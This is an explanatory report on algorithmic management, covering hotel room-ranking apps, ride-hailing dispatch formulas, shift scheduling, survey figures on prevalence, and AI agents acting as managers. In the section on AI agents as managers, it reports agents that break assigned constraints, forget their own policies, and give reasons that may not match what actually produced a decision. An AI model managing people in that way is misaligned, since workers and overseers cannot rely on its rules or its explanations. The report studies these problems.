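# AI systems that manage and instruct people, and the loss of human decision authority

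## What does it mean for AI to manage people, and what is decision authority?

Algorithmic management is the use of software, with or without artificial intelligence (AI), to do all or part of a human manager's tasks. The software may draw up the rota, hand out jobs, match customers to workers, or time or score the work. Ride-hailing apps such as Uber made the practice well known, and researchers have since studied it in warehouses, factories, shops and hotels. Much of the worry about it concerns decision authority, which is the power to decide what work is done, who does it and how. When software takes over a manager's task, some of that power usually shifts as well, but not always to the software.

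### One working day, run two ways

Under the older system in large American hotels, a supervisor hands out paper lists of rooms in the morning, and each housekeeper picks her own order. Proof News' *More Stress, Fewer Breaks* includes Elsa Roldan, a housekeeper who used to carry a clipboard around a Las Vegas hotel and decide the order almost entirely herself. When a "do not disturb" sign let Luz Nuñez, who cleans at a resort near Palm Springs, skip a room, she used the extra minutes to clean behind the headboard and above the mirror in the next one.

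In the newer version, the list is on a phone. An app called HotSOS Housekeeping ranks the rooms using check-outs, requests for early check-in and the names of VIP guests. After Roldan's hotel adopted it in 2019, the ranking sent her back and forth between floors with a heavy cart, and she sometimes spent 20 minutes just travelling. When Nuñez logs a "do not disturb" sign now, another room number appears in her queue. She has to earn 420 credits a day, each representing roughly a minute of expected cleaning.

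Several decisions changed hands between the two versions:

- The housekeeper no longer chooses the order of her rooms.
- She no longer chooses what to do with the minutes a skipped room frees up.
- Nobody on the floor weighs a VIP's early arrival against a long walk with a cart. The ranking has already done so.
- In hotels that turn on automatic dispatch, the supervisor no longer picks who gets the next job.

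The app did not take over every management decision. Spektor, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Working Together*, spent three days at a unionised West Coast hotel and interviewed 60 people about a similar app, which they call UpKeep. UpKeep cannot fire or discipline anyone. Some workers also don't mind taking instructions from an app. A third housekeeper told Proof News that she found her app handy for the list and for asking her supervisor for a bedsheet.

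The UpKeep study describes an app that lets a hotel choose whether supervisors or the app assign jobs, and whether housekeepers can skip rooms and come back to them or must follow a fixed order. At the hotel in the study, bargaining with the union had produced settings that gave workers more discretion. Somebody chose the settings in either version of UpKeep, so "the app took the decision" is a poor description of both.

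### What counts as algorithmic management

The definition at the head of this section follows the OECD working paper *Algorithmic management in the workplace*. *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, an OECD brief on the same employer survey, sorts the tools into those that instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. Monitoring covers seven uses, from logging hours to analysing the tone of phone calls. The four evaluation uses are setting targets, rewarding good performance, sanctioning poor performance and keeping a leaderboard.

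The instruction group matters most here, because its tools settle what people do next. It also has four uses:

- allocating work schedules
- allocating work activities
- assigning clients to workers
- providing task instructions

In this list, "instruction" means telling or training workers how to do their jobs, as when a headset directs a warehouse picker to a shelf or a screen shows a new hire the steps of an assembly. "Instructional" has the same sense when writers apply it to such software. School teaching and classroom software are a separate subject.

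The OECD's definition is broad. It includes tools that only collect data about workers, and it does not require AI, which helps explain why nine in ten American firms in the survey count as users. A law about AI, such as the European Union's AI Act, therefore covers only some of these tools. Whether a tool uses AI matters less to who decides than one might expect. A fixed sorting rule can take the choice of room order away from a housekeeper as completely as a language model can. AI does affect the amount of higher-level planning, above the room list, that software can do.

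### From Taylor's planning room to the ride-hailing app

People have long worked from task lists that someone else put in order. In *The Principles of Scientific Management*, first published in 1911, Taylor (1919) argued that management should take over all the planning that workmen had done from their own experience. His reasons included that nobody can work at a machine and a desk at the same time, and that planning and execution in most cases call for different types of men. Under his system, management planned each man's work at least a day ahead and usually gave him written instructions covering the task, the method and "the exact time allowed for doing it". A man who did the job properly within that time earned 30 to 100 per cent on top of his ordinary wage.

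Instructions written on a card the day before don't account for a guest who checks out early. Computers made instructions easier to update, and by the 1970s manufacturers were using them to direct labour. Cost also encouraged companies to direct workers with software. *Taylorism on steroids or enabling autonomy?*, a systematic review of the research, describes an argument by Simon Schaupp, who studies the history of automation: fully automating a production process takes heavy investment, so companies have often kept the people, who are more flexible than robots, and used software to control them more closely. On this view, the jobs that software has partly taken over so far are largely those of managers.

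The term "algorithmic management" came from research on ride-hailing. *Working with Machines* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2015) drew on interviews with 21 Uber and Lyft drivers and 12 passengers, along with 128 posts from drivers' forums and 132 of the companies' own blog posts and notices. It matched three features of the apps to three roles of a human manager: assigning passengers to decision-making, the map of surge prices to providing information, and ratings and acceptance rates to evaluation. These features allowed a few managers in each city to oversee hundreds or thousands of drivers. The term covers both the software and the company arrangements that make it effective. For example, drivers have a reason to accept the requests on their phones because those who ignore too many may lose access to the platform.

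Wood (2024), in *Algorithmic Management*, writes that the concept also had a political effect. Platform companies presented themselves as neutral infrastructure on which two sets of entrepreneurs met, and the research made it hard to deny that the companies were managing people.

### Formal and real authority

Formal authority is the recognised right to make or approve a decision, while real authority is effective control over the outcome. A supervisor who approves the software's rota every Monday in ten seconds, without reading it, has formal authority but not real authority. The distinction comes from a 1997 economic model by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole. According to Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, the model's lesson is that real authority goes to whoever controls information and initiative. A system that chooses which options to present and frames the trade-offs can therefore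 gain real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off.

A worker can also make decisions without formal authority to make them. Roldan may never have had a written right to choose the order in which she cleaned rooms, but she chose it because she was the one in the corridor. Academic work on housekeeping often calls this discretion, which *From Rhythms to Stop, Drop and Roll* (2025) defines as latitude to make decisions. Such discretion is fragile when it depends on nobody else knowing which rooms are finished, because a phone can report each one.

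Organizations can use the same AI software and give decision authority to different people. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) describes two hypothetical manufacturers with the same AI and similar staff. One routes the AI's recommendations to department supervisors, and line workers receive instructions. The other lets operators see the reasons for a recommendation and override it. The UpKeep settings show the same freedom of choice in a real product.

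*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation as a sequence of decisions about allocating tasks that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. In practice, some of these may be transferred without the others. For example, a hotel manager may still have to answer for a room that wasn't ready on time after losing any say in who cleaned it.

### A scale of delegation

Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, distinguish a system's authority, which is the set of decisions it may make, from its autonomy, which is how independently it makes them in practice. Both come in degrees, which engineers have graded for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remote-controlled undersea work. Four steps are enough for workplaces. In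 the table, "decides" means only that the software's output takes effect without a person choosing it.

| Step | In the hotel | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The system informs | The screen shows which guests have left | Make the plan |
| The system recommends | The app proposes a room order, which has no effect until the supervisor sends it | Accept, change or reject it |
| The system decides unless a person objects | The list goes straight to the phones, and staff can reorder it | Notice a problem and step in |
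| The system decides alone | The list goes out and nobody can change it before work starts | Nothing, short of changing the system later |

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) also grades autonomy, by the role left to the user. AI agents are systems that use tools such as email or payments to work towards a goal over many steps. The user may be an operator, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver or an observer. The agent contacts an approver when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs permission. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch. The Monday-morning supervisor illustrates a design problem the paper raises at the approver level, which is how to prevent "user disengagement and meaningless approvals".

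Steps on the scale apply to individual decisions, so one product can be at several steps at once. UpKeep, for example, may dispatch jobs automatically but have no power over dismissals. The step also depends on whose position one takes. When the list is locked, the system decides alone as far as the housekeeper is concerned, but her manager can change the setting.

A right to object also gives workers less authority than it appears to in the table when each use counts against them. When Lee and colleagues did their study, an Uber driver had 15 seconds to accept a request and could exercise a formal right of objection by letting the time run out. Each refusal lowered the driver's acceptance rate, and the app counted a woman's refusal of a man without a photograph late at night the same as any other.

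Most workplace systems sit in the lower or middle part of the scale. Wood uses a coarser scale with three levels. Conditional systems rely on human managers to intervene, high systems run without needing them to, and full systems don't allow them to. Most known cases are conditional, and ride-hailing is a rare example of the high level. EPRS (2025), a study from the European Parliament's research service, likewise found that most current applications assist managers rather than fully automate their decisions.

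### Three shifts of authority

Authority can shift from workers to their employer or, for contractors such as Uber and Lyft drivers, to the company running the app. P17, a driver in Lee and colleagues' study, also drove a Yellow Cab. The taxi dispatch system showed him every request and let him choose, and he had learned that certain areas produced airport trips on Thursdays at around four o'clock. Uber and Lyft assigned him passengers instead, and he felt he could no longer use the strategies he had built up. People he never met now made that choice, and another driver said of the matching rules that "it's up to whoever engineers their iPhone app".

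Authority can also shift within management, from line managers, who supervise workers directly, up to head office. Wood cites a study of Amazon by Briken and Taylor, who found that management there "consists of executing decisions based on data analytics". The warehouse manager still gives the order, but somebody else configured the system that produced it. Authority may also move outside the firm. Park uses the term "stacked delegation" for a company delegating judgement to an AI model whose limits an outside vendor has set. Park tested an open-weight language model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, before and after the developer's alignment training, which steers a model towards chosen values. After the training, the model was much less able to change its recommendation, even when the business context gave it good reason to. A company that rents a commercial model cannot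 undo that training by rewriting its prompts.

The remaining shift, from people to the system itself, is a much stronger claim because it requires that no worker, line manager, executive or vendor effectively settles the matter any longer. Trumpler and colleagues describe what this could look like in supply chains. At low autonomy, an agent carries out tasks that people have designed. At higher levels it creates the tasks, then breaks the goal into parts, and at the top it interprets what the goal means. A hotel agent at the top level might be told to "keep guests happy", then work out what this requires, create the jobs and assign them to staff. Even at this level, a human still owns the goal and so keeps formal authority. Whether people also keep real authority depends on how much such a vague goal still limits what the agent decides. Trumpler and colleagues tested their measure of autonomy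 in a simulated beer supply chain, where the agents had no workforce to direct.

Most research on algorithmic management documents workers losing choices, which does not show that machines are taking charge. In Las Vegas, the hotel housekeepers' union spent three years contesting HotSOS, and in late 2022 major employers on the Strip agreed to let housekeepers sequence their assigned rooms again and to turn on a feature that mostly keeps them near their stations. The employers could return the decision because they still had the authority to make it. During the dispute, Roldan could have made the same complaint about "a device telling you, 'move here, move there'" whether her hotel, the software vendor or nobody at all had chosen the ranking. Workers' testimony cannot distinguish these cases, so researchers need to find out whether the people above them understand what the system is doing,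 whether they can change it in time, and how often they do, if ever.

In Las Vegas, the union's secretary-treasurer recalls having to show the company that housekeepers were crisscrossing the building and that it was losing efficiency. If that is right, the hotels could have changed the ranking all along, but for some time nobody with the power to do so noticed its effects.

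## How do these systems plan work, assign it and give instructions?

Most software that directs workers repeats six steps: it forecasts how much work is coming, builds a schedule to cover it, matches workers to jobs, sends instructions, records the results and uses them to update the next round. In shops, the forecast and schedule matter most. Ride-hailing apps mainly match drivers to rides, and the headsets that direct warehouse pickers mainly give instructions. People make choices at every step, and the software repeats those choices thousands of times. This helps explain why a poor ranking of hotel rooms in Las Vegas lasted as long as it did.

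### From a forecast to a rota

A shop's system uses past sales or customer counts to predict how busy each hour of the coming weeks will be. It then uses standard times for each task to calculate how many staff the shop needs. If a cashier can serve 40 people an hour and the forecast for Friday at five o'clock is 120, the shop needs three cashiers. Similarly, filling shelves from 90 crates at two minutes each takes three hours of work.

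*Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (Cox and Oosterwijk, 2024), a study for the Foundation for European Progressive Studies, draws on interviews with workers and union representatives in Finland, Sweden and Norway. It found that employers in Finnish retail get figures like two minutes a crate by timing key tasks, then enter them into the shift-planning software. The head union representative watches the timing, and another union representative told the researchers that it would be wrong to time only the fastest person. If that person takes two minutes a crate and a slower colleague takes two and a half, a delivery planned for three hours will take the colleague three hours and 45 minutes, and the delay will look like the colleague's fault.

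Next the system builds shifts to cover the forecast as cheaply as its rules allow. Suppose the shop needs two people from 9:00 to 17:00 and five from 17:00 until it closes at 20:00, which makes 31 hours of work. If shifts can be any length up to eight hours, two eight-hour shifts and five three-hour shifts cover the need exactly. With the same forecast but a minimum shift of six hours, the cheapest rota has two people from 9:00 to 15:00 and five from 14:00 to 20:00, and the shop pays for 42 hours. Unless somebody enters a minimum, the cheapest rota uses short evening shifts.

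Finnish retail workers suspected that automated planning had given them shorter and more fragmented shifts. The arithmetic makes this plausible, but the suspicion comes from only ten interviews across two industries, which cannot show what shifts the workers would have had without automated planning.

Rest periods, contracted hours, skills and union agreements enter the calculation in the same way as the minimum shift. Some are hard constraints, which rule out any plan that breaks them. Others are soft constraints, which only add a penalty to the plan, and the size of that penalty matters a great deal.

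### Three workers and three jobs

A small case shows why. Ana, Ben and Cho have three jobs to do, one each, and the system has these times on file, in minutes:

| | Job A | Job B | Job C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 14 | 20 |
| Ben | 12 | 20 | 18 |
| Cho | 16 | 15 | 24 |

A planning system needs an objective function, the quantity it has to minimise or maximise. Here that is the total number of minutes. There are six ways to divide three jobs among three people, one job each, so the table can list them all. With ten people and ten jobs there are 3,628,800 ways, and the software needs a faster method than listing them. The last column adds a penalty of 5 to any plan that gives job C to Ben, because C is heavy work and Ben did it yesterday.

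| Plan | Total minutes | Score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ana A, Ben C, Cho B | **43** | 48 |
| Ana C, Ben A, Cho B | 47 | **47** |
| Ana B, Ben C, Cho A | 48 | 53 |
| Ana B, Ben A, Cho C | 50 | 50 |
| Ana A, Ben B, Cho C | 54 | 54 |
| Ana C, Ben B, Cho A | 56 | 56 |

The penalty shifts the lifting from Ben, who would otherwise do it again, to Ana. The two best plans are four minutes apart, so any penalty above 4 makes this change and any penalty below 4 has no effect. If a manager set it at 3, the rule for sharing heavy work would still leave Ben with the lifting. Whoever sets the penalty therefore decides who lifts, but Ana and Ben only see a job appear on a phone and may not know that the penalty exists.

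The right size for the penalty also depends on the other rules. Suppose Ana asks not to do C because of a bad back, and her supervisor enters a rule excluding her from it. The quickest plan that spares both Ana and Ben takes 50 minutes, with Cho on C. The plan with Ben on C scores 48, including the penalty, so the system gives the job back to him. The supervisor has helped Ana but, quite possibly without realising it, overruled the earlier decision to protect Ben. To keep Ben off C, somebody would have to raise the penalty above 7.

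Recorded times affect assignments as much as penalties do. If Ana cut her time on C to 15 minutes, the system would assign it to her even without a penalty, because that plan would take only 42 minutes. She would be given more of the heavy job because she had become good at it.

Masters, Vellanki and colleagues (2025), in *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams*, suggest building fairness into the objective function. One criterion they mention is envy-freeness, which means that nobody would prefer someone else's assignment. If people care only about minutes, no plan in the table is envy-free, because A is the quickest job for both Ana and Ben. Taking turns is fairer. If the system penalizes giving C to whoever did it last, it alternates between the two best plans, and each of the three works exactly 30 minutes over two days. The firm loses four minutes compared with giving Ben the heavy job both days,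 and a person still has to judge whether the fairer split justifies that loss.

### Dispatch: the same calculation every few seconds

*A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes how Lyft matches drivers with riders across a whole city. Every few seconds, the system gathers the unmatched requests and available drivers into a batch. It removes unsuitable pairs, gives each remaining pair a weight and picks the combination with the highest total weight, using each driver and rider at most once.

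Batching can shorten total pickup time compared with always sending the nearest car. In the paper's example, Driver B is two minutes from Rider 1 and Driver A is three, so the nearest-car rule sends B. Rider 2 then requests a car, five minutes from B and ten from A. Because B is already taken, A makes the ten-minute trip, and the two pickups take 12 minutes in total. If the system had waited and matched both riders together, it would have sent A to Rider 1 and B to Rider 2, for a total of eight minutes.

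The weights play the same part as the minutes and penalties in the table. For years, most improvements at Lyft came down to a careful choice of weights and filters. In 2021 the company introduced a system that adjusts the weights itself, through reinforcement learning, in which software improves its decisions by using feedback on their results. It keeps a running estimate of what an average driver in each place, at each time, will earn over the next few hours. Leaving aside a discount for later earnings, the weight of a trip is:

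expected fare + (1 − chance of cancellation) × (value of the destination − value of the current place)

Suppose a driver is in a spot worth $200 and has two possible trips, each with a one-in-ten chance of cancellation. A $20 fare to a quiet suburb worth $180 scores 20 + 0.9 × (−20), or 2. A $12 fare to a busy district worth $210 scores 12 + 0.9 × 10, or 21. The system ranks the $12 trip higher because of what the driver is likely to earn afterward. That may be sensible for an average driver, but one who lives in the suburb and wants to go home would choose the $20 trip, and the formula doesn't account for that preference.

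Lyft tested the system by switching it on and off across its markets for weeks. By the company's own figures, requests it could not match with a driver fell by 13 per cent, and the extra rides were worth more than $30 million a year in revenue. Azagirre and colleagues considered using deep neural networks to estimate the values, but thought they were not transparent enough to use in real time for such a critical part of the business.

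DiDi, the Chinese ride-hailing company, has since used a neural network for the whole matching step, as described in *GenMatch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In the usual arrangement, one set of models predicts how likely the driver is to accept and how likely the passenger or the driver is to cancel afterwards. A formula written by people turns these predictions into weights, which a standard matching method uses to pair drivers with passengers. The new model replaces all three stages. It takes in the whole batch and picks pairs one after another, based on what it has learned from past rides about which kinds of pair end in a completed trip. In live tests in three cities outside China, the completion rate rose by 3.9 per cent and drivers' income by 3.0 per cent compared with the old method.

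Those are real gains for drivers as well as for DiDi, but the new model makes it harder to find how competing factors are weighed. With a written formula, an engineer can look up how much a likely cancellation counts against a match and change the number. In the new model, that trade-off is spread across learned parameters. People chose to have the model learn from completed rides and chose which business signals it receives, such as pickup time and platform revenue, but they no longer write down how to balance those signals.

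### Headsets and time stamps

A warehouse picker wearing a headset gets instructions more often than a ride-hailing driver, who gets one assignment and then drives for a while. The system turns customers' orders into a route past the shelves, and a synthetic voice gives the picker the first location. Each time the picker confirms an item, the voice gives the next location.

Cox and Oosterwijk report that one worker at a Swedish warehouse with such headsets described hearing the voice in dreams. Other Swedish warehouses bring the goods to the workers, who stand in one place and follow packing instructions on a screen. This reduced some of the injuries from picking by hand but caused repetitive strain.

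The amount of work each instruction covers affects how much a worker can still decide. A picker with a paper list can choose the order, as the hotel housekeepers once did, but a picker who hears one location at a time cannot.

Each confirmation also records where the picker was and how long the item took, and supervisors at the headset warehouse could follow workers in real time. These records can be used to update the standard times, but someone has to interpret them first. Finnish waste-collection drivers run late on routes that, according to a union representative, leave out "this thing called the Finnish winter". A time stamp doesn't show whether a truck is late because the driver was slow or because the route was bad. The dispatchers used to be former drivers, who would have known the difference, but they have been replaced by young engineers who can operate the software.

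Updating is also limited because a system gets results only for the assignments it makes, and better interpretation does not fix this. Liu and colleagues note that pairs DiDi never offered to a driver have no recorded outcomes, and they designed their model to carry over patterns from similar pairs that do have them. A simpler system may keep the old figure. If Cho never gets job C, the 24-minute figure will stay on file however much Cho improves.

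### How an AI agent manages

Somebody has to turn the problem into numbers before any of these systems can start, but a language model, which produces text in response to text, can start from a sentence. Developers make a language model into a manager by connecting it to software that turns some of its text into actions, such as sending an email or changing a rota.

Masters and colleagues describe an agent that receives a goal from a person, such as an updated quarterly report for a client, along with preferences about cost, speed and quality and some limits it must respect. The agent breaks the goal into tasks and writes a plan showing which tasks must wait for others. It then works in cycles. In each cycle, the software gives the model the plan, a list of available workers and recent messages, and the model chooses an action. It can inspect a task, split it up, assign it to a person or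 another AI, or write to a worker. The software carries out the action, and the next cycle begins with the result. Some systems divide this work among several agents. Andon Labs, a startup that runs small businesses under AI managers as experiments, puts a lead agent in charge of others that handle procurement, customer messages and logistics (Fortune, 2026).

Suppose a manager asks such an agent to get jobs A, B and C done quickly and to be fair about who does C, the heavy one. The request doesn't specify a penalty of 5, so the agent has to work out what "fair" means. It might write a rule that nobody does C two days running, give C to Ana and send her a message explaining why. If Ana replies that her wrist hurts, the agent can change the plan. The conventional system can't adjust for her wrist until somebody enters an exclusion.

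Workers can also tell the agent things it doesn't know. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs on an agent that ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff objected, the agent suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode.

Unlike a conventional optimiser, an agent writes its own rules and gives its own reasons. The reasons give a worker something to argue with, although they are also text generated by the model and may not match what actually produced the decision. The rules are less dependable than a penalty in an optimiser, which applies on every run. An agent's rule is usually a stored note that has an effect only if the software returns it to the model at the right moment. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) reports that the agent running Andon Market, a shop in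 San Francisco, wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it until people at Andon Labs told it to search its memory.

Agents can also break rules in their assigned tasks. Masters and colleagues tested managers built on GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, on 20 simulated projects with simulated workers. One version reasoned about what to do at every step, while another assigned every task at the start and then left the team alone.

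| Manager | Goal completion | Keeping to constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Reasons at every step | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Assigns everything at the start | 0.50 | 0.48 |

The agent that kept managing achieved less than the one that stopped, though it respected the constraints better. It was also far slower, partly because tasks waiting for a simulated human held up other work. Newer models may well do better, since GPT-5 split up tasks 14 times as often as the older GPT-4.1, which spent more of its effort on messages and status checks. But none of these agents came close to the reliability of a correctly working optimiser, which never returns a plan that breaks a hard constraint.

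One way round the problem is to let each kind of software do what it is good at. Maritan (2025), in *StaffPro*, combines a language model with a conventional scheduler. Supervisors can describe an aim in ordinary words, and the model rates how well a possible schedule meets it. The schedule still has to satisfy fixed constraints on deadlines, required roles and daily workload. Formally, the system looks for the permitted schedule that maximises a combination of scores, for instance

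c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + … + cₙuₙ

where each u is a score for one aim and each c is the importance that a supervisor gives it. The penalty for Ben is one of these terms with a negative c.

The model also reads workers' feedback and keeps a profile of each person's skills and preferences, graded from "strong aversion" to "strong preference". Somebody who turns down a late job because a child is ill may get out of it that day but also be recorded as averse to late jobs. Maritan tested the system only on a simulated consulting firm, so how real employees would react to such a profile is unknown.

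### Where people still choose

Both kinds of system leave people choices at five points, though often different people.

| Choice | Scheduling or dispatch system | AI agent as manager |
|---|---|---|
| Objective: what counts as a good plan | Head office or the platform's engineers, through weights and penalties | The owner or client, in words; the agent fills in the detail |
| Constraints: what no plan may do | Lawmakers, unions and employers agree them; managers or vendors enter them | The owner sets limits and developers decide which tools the agent has; the agent adds rules of its own |
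| Data: what the system knows | Whoever times the tasks and selects the records | Whoever connects the files and message channels, and workers through their replies |
| Exceptions: when a rule should give way | A supervisor or planner, if the software has a field for the case | The agent first, then a person if somebody escalates it |
| Override: who can depart from the plan | Supervisors with editing rights, workers with a right to refuse, engineers who can switch systems | The owner, or a reviewer whose approval the agent needs |

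The people in the middle column don't always work for the same firm as the people they direct. In Swedish passenger transport, the customer that buys the service sets the time allowed for picking up and dropping off. A driver who needs the toilet has to call the customer's traffic planners, who may tell the driver to wait until after the next ride. The driver's own manager has little say over this, and Cox and Oosterwijk found that such managers had few opportunities or incentives to take complaints to the customer.

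Scheduling systems in Swedish retail moved decisions up to higher management, and shop-floor managers had to deal with unhappy staff without the authority to change the rota. In a Finnish retail case, the software drafts the shifts from its predictions, and workers are directly involved in settling the final version. A union representative there thought this helped the company keep its staff.

DiDi's drivers have a narrower override. They can decline the ride they are offered, but they cannot pick a different one from the batch. Engineers decided in advance that the older matching engine would take over automatically if the new model fails or takes too long. Field experiments can measure how often workers depart from an instruction when they are free to do so.

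A person can override an agent's decision by writing to the agent, which is much easier than finding the right penalty in a scheduling system. But the override is also easier to lose, because if a supervisor tells an agent never to give Ana job C, the software must retrieve that instruction every morning. In a design like Maritan's, the supervisor can instead enter the exclusion as a constraint, which the scheduler will enforce whether or not the language model retrieves the instruction.

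## How common is direction by software, and what do managers and workers report?

The OECD found that about seven in ten firms in four large European countries use software to instruct their workers. Yet fewer than one in five employees across the European Union report that a computer program allocates their tasks. Both figures can be right, because a firm counts as a user even if the software directs only a few of its staff. Surveys like these can show roughly how widely the tools are used, but they are weaker evidence of who makes the decisions, because managers and workers each see only part of the process.

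### How common it is

The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers, about one per firm, in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Japan and the United States, and published the results in February 2025. Managers reported which of 15 tools their firms provide, including the four instruction tools. A firm with any one of the 15 counts as a user of algorithmic management.

| Firms that provide at least one tool | United States | Four European countries | Japan |
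|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the 15 | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| For instruction | about 90% | 69% | 25% |
| For monitoring | about 90% | 67% | 32% |
| For evaluation | about 90% | 35% | 11% |

Within Europe, the share of firms with instruction tools ranged from 64 per cent in Italy to 74 per cent in France. Nearly every American firm that had one kind of tool also had the other two, and more than three-quarters of American managers reported ten or more of the 15. This may be partly because a single product can include scheduling, time-keeping and performance scores. Managers may also have counted features that their firm owns but hardly uses.

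Managers at firms that used none of the tools most often gave cost as the reason. In Japan and the European countries, the second most common reason was staff resistance, so workers there seem to have some say over whether firms adopt the software.

The OECD's broad definition raises these totals: a café where staff clock in on a tablet can count, even if nobody ever analyses the times. Counting any one tool out of 15 also pushes the total up. Suppose each tool were present in only 10 per cent of firms, and having one made a firm no likelier to have another. The share of firms with at least one would still be

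1 − 0.9¹⁵ = 0.79

or 79 per cent, which happens to be the European figure. With the four instruction tools, 25 per cent each would be enough to give a total of 68 per cent. Real firms tend to adopt several tools together, so the individual tools are probably more common than in this example. But "69 per cent of firms use instruction tools" doesn't mean that 69 per cent use software to draw up the rota.

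Surveys of workers produce lower numbers than surveys of firms because a firm counts as a user even if its software directs only some of its staff. If a company with 200 staff uses software to direct the 20 people in its warehouse, a survey of firms counts the company as a user, while a survey of its workers should find that software directs 10 per cent of them. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such survey of workers, by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Interviewers telephoned 70,316 people in all 27 EU countries in late 2024 and early 2025, and found that 24 per cent of workers had their working time allocated automatically.

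Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, found lower figures in its own 2024 survey. According to its *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), a computer program sets the working hours of 10 per cent of EU employees, allocates tasks to 18 per cent and monitors the performance of 19 per cent. Eurofound's *Prevalence of algorithmic management in the EU by sector (%)* (2026), a chart from the same survey, counts anyone who said that a program does the task even "to some extent", so a strict threshold does not explain the low figures. Since the two surveys cover the same countries at about the same time, the gap between 24 and 10 per cent probably comes mostly from how interviewers put the question.

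Workers can also be wrong about whether software directs them. A shop assistant who reads a printed rota on the staffroom wall may never learn that software drafted it. But a loosely worded question can make almost anyone appear to be directed by software. Haaga-Helia, a Finnish university of applied sciences, found that 49 per cent of knowledge workers in Finland had "encountered" AI-driven management, although professionals are among the groups that report less of it to Eurofound.

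The newest figure comes from a Flash Eurobarometer, a quick poll for the European Commission, in October 2026. EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) reports that 42 per cent of small, medium-sized and slightly larger companies use AI or algorithmic management, and another 21 per cent plan to. This includes AI that has nothing to do with managing staff. The most common use was customer service, at 47 per cent, and 30 per cent named logistics, planning and staff scheduling. Those must be shares of the companies that use such systems, as The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) presents them, because only 42 per cent of all companies use them at all. So only about 13 per cent of all the companies surveyed (30 per cent of 42) use them for planning of any kind, and some of those are planning deliveries rather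 than shifts.

EPRS found a similar spread in older surveys, from 14.5 per cent of firms in a 2024 survey of workplace risks to an average of 51.3 per cent in an earlier Eurobarometer. It advises caution because the surveys cover different respondents and topics. Eurofound's figure of 18 per cent of employees is probably the best single estimate for Europe of the narrower practice of software telling people what to do next. But it dates from 2024, so it reflects scheduling and dispatch systems much more than AI agents.

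### Do managers still make the decisions?

Sixty per cent of the managers in the OECD survey thought that the tools improved the quality of their decisions. They said they had more information, decided faster and felt more autonomous. Managers would probably report less autonomy if software were taking decisions away from them, so these answers are some evidence that this is not happening generally.

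It is not strong evidence, though, because a manager's sense of autonomy can rise in different ways. The software may let her decide something that used to need her boss's approval, or something her staff used to decide for themselves, such as the order in which they clean hotel rooms. In the second case, she reports more autonomy because authority has moved from the workers to their employer.

Or she may have gained nothing. A program might go through thousands of possible rotas and show her three. She picks one in a minute and feels, correctly, that nobody forced her to, but she may not know which rule the program used to discard the others. She has formal authority over the rota, while much of the real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, may lie with whoever set the program's rules. She would give the same survey answer in all three cases.

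The answer also depends on the manager's rank. Mid-level managers are more likely than shop-floor supervisors to have a say in how a system works. Özdemir and colleagues (2026), cited in *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026), found that frontline supervisors take the blame for outcomes they can neither fully understand nor contest. Mid-level managers could therefore gain authority while the supervisors below them lose it, and an average over mid-level managers alone would show only the gain.

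Nearly two-thirds of managers who use the tools told the OECD about at least one problem. The most common, reported by 28 per cent, was unclear accountability when a decision turns out wrong. This doesn't necessarily mean that managers have lost control, since a manager may choose the rota herself and still be unsure whether she or the vendor would answer for a mistake. The 27 per cent who said they could not follow the software's logic are more relevant to the loss of decision authority. A manager who doesn't know why a program recommends a plan has little basis for rejecting it, even if she is entitled to.

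Companies sound more confident in the Eurobarometer, where 90 per cent said that people take the decisions. According to EUbusiness, only 2 per cent of decisions are fully automated. But a supervisor who approves a rota without reading it would also say that people take the decisions, so these figures do not show how carefully managers consider each recommendation. Forty-nine per cent of the companies do not trust AI or automated systems with decisions about staff, which may make some of them check recommendations more closely.

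Researchers would need to know how often people override the software to tell the two apart, and none of these results includes that. Even an override rate can mislead. A manager who accepts 98 of 100 plans may have read them all and agreed with nearly all, or may have opened only two. The software's logs would be more useful than asking her, because they record how long a plan was on the screen and what changed before approval.

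Managers' answers about their staff also need careful interpretation. Almost two-thirds of the firms in the OECD survey say they consult workers or their representatives about the tools. TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, a response from the body representing trade unions at the OECD, points out that these consultations mainly involve managers.

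### Strain and the loss of choice

Workers' reports are less favorable than managers'. According to Eurofound, employees who work under automated scheduling, task allocation or performance monitoring generally reported more job strain than those who don't. Job strain means that a job's demands exceed the resources for meeting them, such as autonomy and support.

Among the types of software, scheduling and monitoring had the strongest link with strain, and task allocation had the weakest. In jobs that were already strained, monitoring was associated with somewhat more exhaustion, more conflict between work and family, and less engagement. Task allocation made no difference in those jobs, and automated scheduling may have helped slightly. Workers seem to find it harder to have a program score them than to have one tell them what to do next.

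These interviews took place at a single point in time, so they cannot show that software caused the strain. A call centre may buy monitoring software because it already runs on harsh targets, and those targets could be causing the strain. Comparing the three functions doesn't establish the cause either, because each function is common in different occupations. An experiment can separate cause from coincidence. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) mention that the OECD attempted one on worker consultation in three German firms.

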